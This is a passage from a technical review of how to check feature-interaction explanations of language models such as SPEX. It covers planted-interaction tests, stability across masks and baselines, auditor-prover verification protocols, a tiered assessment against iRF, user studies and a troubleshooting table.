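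If the search finds all of 60 planted sets, the asker can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent of sets of that kind. This result may not hold for other kinds. SPEX works well on random parities of five features, where boosted trees fail, while boosted trees work well on staircases. Tests on either form don't show how a method handles long ANDs. The planted sets should therefore include several forms and sizes, and the asker should report the detection rate for each.

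### New masks and new baselines

Another check is to repeat the search with new masks and compare the lists of interactions. *XAI-Arena* (2026) measures the stability of feature scores by their cosine similarity, the correlation of their ranks, and the overlap of the top k features. It compares explanations of slightly altered inputs, but the same measures work for repeated runs on one input. For a regression or tree surrogate, the asker can resample the stored answers and refit. SPEX needs its masks in complete blocks, so a full repeat for 100 features takes another 31,488 queries.

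Two runs also give a rough estimate of how many sets both have missed. Suppose each finds 80 sets and 60 appear on both lists. Each run found three quarters of what the other found, which suggests a total of about 107 sets, or about 7 more than the 100 the two runs found between them. This estimate is probably too low because it assumes that all sets are equally easy to find, while both runs tend to find the heaviest ones.

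A stable list can still be wrong. For example, boosted trees would miss a lone parity of five features in nearly every run. People and automated judges may mistake stability for accuracy. In *XAI-Arena*, language models rated explanations from SHAP and LIME, two standard methods that score single features. The faithfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.75 with rank stability. This may be partly because SHAP was both more stable and more highly rated.

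To detect effects that come from the replacement itself, the asker has to change the baseline, because new masks all use the same replacement. This doesn't require repeating the whole search. Testing ten pairs with three different replacements takes at most 91 runs, because all the tests share the run on the full input. Interactions generally grow with the input's distance from the baseline, so their sizes will differ between replacements, and it is better to compare their signs and ranks. If a pair's interaction disappears when synonyms replace the blanks, it may have reflected how the model reacts to blanks.

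*ICE* (2026) found that how a test removes words matters for single-word scores too. On short film reviews, explanations looked more faithful when the test deleted words than when it removed them another way. On long reviews, the reverse was true for most models. In 18 of the 56 English set-ups with deletion, the explanations had a win rate below 50 percent, which *ICE* classes as anti-faithful. Most of these explanations used gradients and gave the highest scores to function words at the start of the sentence.

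### Agreement with human annotations

For questions from HotpotQA, Kang and colleagues compared the interactions with the sentences that annotators had marked as necessary. If A is the set of marked sentences and S₁, …, S_r are the r strongest interactions, the recovery score is

(1/r) Σ |A ∩ Sᵢ| / |Sᵢ|, summed over i from 1 to r.

Suppose the annotators marked sentences 4, 17 and 60. A method that reports {4}, {17} and {60} as three separate effects scores 1, and so does one that reports the single interaction {4,17,60}, although the two reports describe very different models. The formula also doesn't penalise omissions, so a method that reports {4}, {17} and {4,17} scores 1 despite omitting sentence 60.

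A list of marked sentences doesn't show how the sentences combine. Two of them might each supply half of the answer, or both might state the same fact. Annotators could confirm an interaction by recording whether a reader can still answer the question from each subset of the marked sentences. Three sentences have only eight subsets. The results would give a value function for human readers, and one could compare its interactions with the model's.

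Even then, agreement would show only that the model and the readers use the text in similar ways. A model can be right for reasons that no annotator would give. On a dataset where people had marked the words that justify an answer, *ICE* found no correlation between agreement with these marks and faithfulness for three language models (all correlations were below 0.04 in absolute value).

### Checking a list without making queries

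All the tests so far, except the comparison with annotations, require running the model on chosen inputs or at least on random masks. Someone checking a list can't always do this. For example, a developer might publish the main interactions of a closed model, and an auditor might have only a sample of its outputs on random masks.

False entries are easy to catch, because the auditor can estimate the coefficient of each listed set by averaging over the sample. Omissions are the hard part. Finding a missing set from random examples alone is as hard as learning a noisy parity. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, solve this by letting the auditor, whom they call the verifier, question the developer, whom they call the prover. The prover can query the model but may lie. One round of their protocol runs as follows:

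1. The verifier takes a few random masks with known outputs, secretly picks one feature, and toggles it in all of them.
2. The verifier sends the prover a scrambled description of every mask that one can form by adding the toggled masks together.
3. For each of these masks, the prover reports the model's output after toggling feature 1, then feature 2, and so on. Toggling the secret feature restores the original masks, so the verifier can check those answers.
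4. From the answers, the verifier works out the heavy sets. It tries every possible pattern of signs that a parity could have on the masks in the description. For each pattern, it takes a majority vote on each feature to decide whether toggling that feature flips the sign.

The prover doesn't know which feature is secret, so if more than a fraction θ/4 of the answers for some feature are false, the verifier catches the lie with probability at least θ/(4n) per round. About (4n/θ) ln(1/δ) rounds are therefore enough. For 100 features, θ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, Goldwasser and colleagues' constants give 18,425 rounds with 26 random masks each, or about 480,000 known outputs. The prover has to supply more than 10¹⁴ answers, which would take about 39,000 years at 100 a second.

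In *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024) make the number of random examples independent of n. They use random strings to sort the sets into bins, much as SPEX does, so that each bin probably holds at most one heavy set. The verifier then estimates the sum of the fourth powers of the coefficients in each bin. This sum equals the average, with suitable signs, of the product of the outputs at four masks. Three of the masks are random, and the fourth is the sum of those three and a random selection of the strings.

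The fourth power suppresses small coefficients. If a bin holds one coefficient of 0.3 and a hundred of 0.05, the square root of the sum of squares is 0.58, but the fourth root of the sum of fourth powers is 0.31. So the verifier learns the size of the largest coefficient in each bin without knowing its set. If the prover's list contains nothing that large for the bin, the verifier rejects the list.

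To estimate these averages, the verifier sends queries to the prover and hides among them one random mask whose output it already knows. Each query looks uniformly random on its own, so the verifier catches a prover who falsifies one of Q answers with probability 1/Q, and repeating the protocol on the order of Q times makes cheating very risky. The number of draws doesn't depend on n, but it can still be large. For a coefficient of 0.1, the fourth power is 0.0001, and estimating it to within half its size takes about 400 million draws.

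Both protocols cover only functions with two output values on uniformly random inputs, so an auditor would have to adapt them to real-valued outputs before using them on a real model. The identity that Gur and colleagues use holds for any real-valued function, but the number of draws grows with the eighth power of the output range. The majority vote in Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol needs two-valued answers. The auditor could record only whether each output is above the median, but the heavy sets would then be those of this simplified function rather than the model. The model must also return the same output every time it receives the same input. If the auditor has to tolerate small differences, the prover can alter every answer by that amount.

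The auditor would also need a trusted source for the known outputs, and both sides would have to agree on the model version, the baseline and the output number. With such a source, the auditor can often check the list without a prover. As computed in the previous section, 75,000 random masks are enough to estimate every coefficient on up to five of 100 words to the accuracy needed at θ = 0.1. If a developer published signed outputs for that many random masks, anyone could check the list for omitted sets of up to five words. The protocols are worthwhile only for larger sets.

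Checking is much easier with a second prover. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) considers a learner who has to choose the better of two models of a true function, with help from two competing provers, at least one of whom is honest. For interactions, the true function would be the language model and the two candidates would be rival surrogates. The learner sends both provers the same random inputs. If their answers differ anywhere, the learner queries the language model on one disputed input and believes the prover who was right about it. That one query is enough to choose a surrogate whose error is within a fixed margin of the better one's.

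Canetti and colleagues also show how to settle a dispute between two provers about a sum over all inputs. One prover states the total and the totals of two halves, the other points to a half that is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until a single input remains, which the learner checks. A Fourier coefficient is such a sum divided by 2ⁿ, so this method could settle a dispute about one coefficient exactly. But the honest prover must know the model's outputs for all masks, which is realistic for 20 features and impossible for 100.

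### A graded assessment of SPEX

In November 2026, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* proposed five tiers of evidence for explanation methods and applied them to SPEX and other methods. For comparison, it used iterative random forests (iRF), which find interactions by looking for features that repeatedly appear together on decision-tree paths.

| Tier | Evidence required | SPEX | iRF |
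|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An accurate model, a faithful explanation and a relevant task | Partial | Robust |
| 2 | Efficient review by independent experts | Partial | Partial |
| 3 | Stable results with one clear meaning | Unaddressed | Robust |
| 4 | Success across many datasets and fields | Partial | Partial |
| 5 | New experiments that confirm the findings | Unaddressed | Robust |

The iRF results were checked in several of the ways described above. The method keeps only interactions that reappear when it resamples the data. In a study of a heart disease, biologists reviewed its candidates blind, with random and middle-ranked interactions mixed in as controls. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of the five suggested genes and gene interactions. For fruit-fly embryos, published experiments supported 80 percent of the method's top 20 pairs.

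The low stability grade seems fair, and repeated runs would be an easy way to improve it. The comparison on the fifth tier is less even. An iRF interaction is a claim about biology, which a laboratory can test. Because a SPEX interaction is a claim about a language model, the corresponding experiment is to change the input and see whether the model responds as predicted. The synonym test on the trolley problem did this, though for a single prompt. The assessment of SPEX was also brief and considered mainly its use on HotpotQA. Bin Yu, one of the assessment's two authors, helped develop both SPEX and iRF, so it isn't an outside review.

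### Whether people can use the lists

A correct list of interactions is of little use if its readers misunderstand it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing interactions by hand can be slow and warn against over-interpreting the results. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) had already called for user studies, but there is still little evidence, and most of it concerns charts for tabular data.

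The existing evidence isn't encouraging. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for end users, only a few participants could correctly read a heatmap of two interacting features. In *FINCH* (2025), Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke tested an interactive tool with five machine-learning experts. All five struggled with the view that separated a feature's own effect from its interactions, and only three eventually felt they understood it.

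The same experts did well with another view that added one condition at a time, showing bicycle rentals by hour, then for weekends only, then for winter weekends only. They rated the tool's usability 82 out of 100. These results suggest showing an interaction as a short series of outputs, like the four rows of the "never fails" table, and giving the signed coefficient only to readers who want it.

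*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with 100 participants in which longer explanations, repeated variables and more separate chunks of information made people slower and less satisfied. A list of Fourier coefficients has all three features, since a single AND of three words produces seven entries besides the constant. Converting the list to Möbius coefficients before showing it to people would reduce this AND to one entry.

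Readers also fill in what an explanation leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people who saw feature-importance scores correctly understood what the scores stated 68 percent of the time. On what the explanation left out, people were right at most 39 percent of the time, whichever type of explanation they saw. A list of interactions leaves out a lot, including the baseline and the variance it doesn't explain, so these should appear next to it.

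Researchers could easily run a direct test of whether the detected interactions are useful to people. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) showed nine annotators the most important words or phrases from film reviews and asked them to guess the model's prediction. A similar test could give one group single-feature scores and another group a list of interactions, then ask both to predict the output after certain words are hidden. If the second group did no better, the extra queries used to find the interactions would not have helped those readers.

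### Common problems and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Low R² on fresh masks | Many small coefficients, or heavy ones that the search missed | Check the errors for missed pairs, then try more queries or coarser features |
| High R², but wrong on the full input | A long AND that random masks rarely satisfy | Test and refit on masks that keep most features |
| Empty list | Threshold too high for the output's scale, or weight spread widely | Compare the threshold with σ and plant interactions of known size |
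| Different lists in different runs | Too few masks, or coefficients close to the threshold | Use more masks and report how often each set appears |
| A set disappears with a new baseline | The model reacts to the replacement | Try synonyms or sampled replacements, and state the baseline |
| Nearly all pairs interact slightly, with the same sign | The output depends on how much is hidden | Correct the outputs separately for each fraction of hidden features |
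| Hiding a reported pair changes nothing | The two changes cancel, as in a parity | Hide each feature separately as well |
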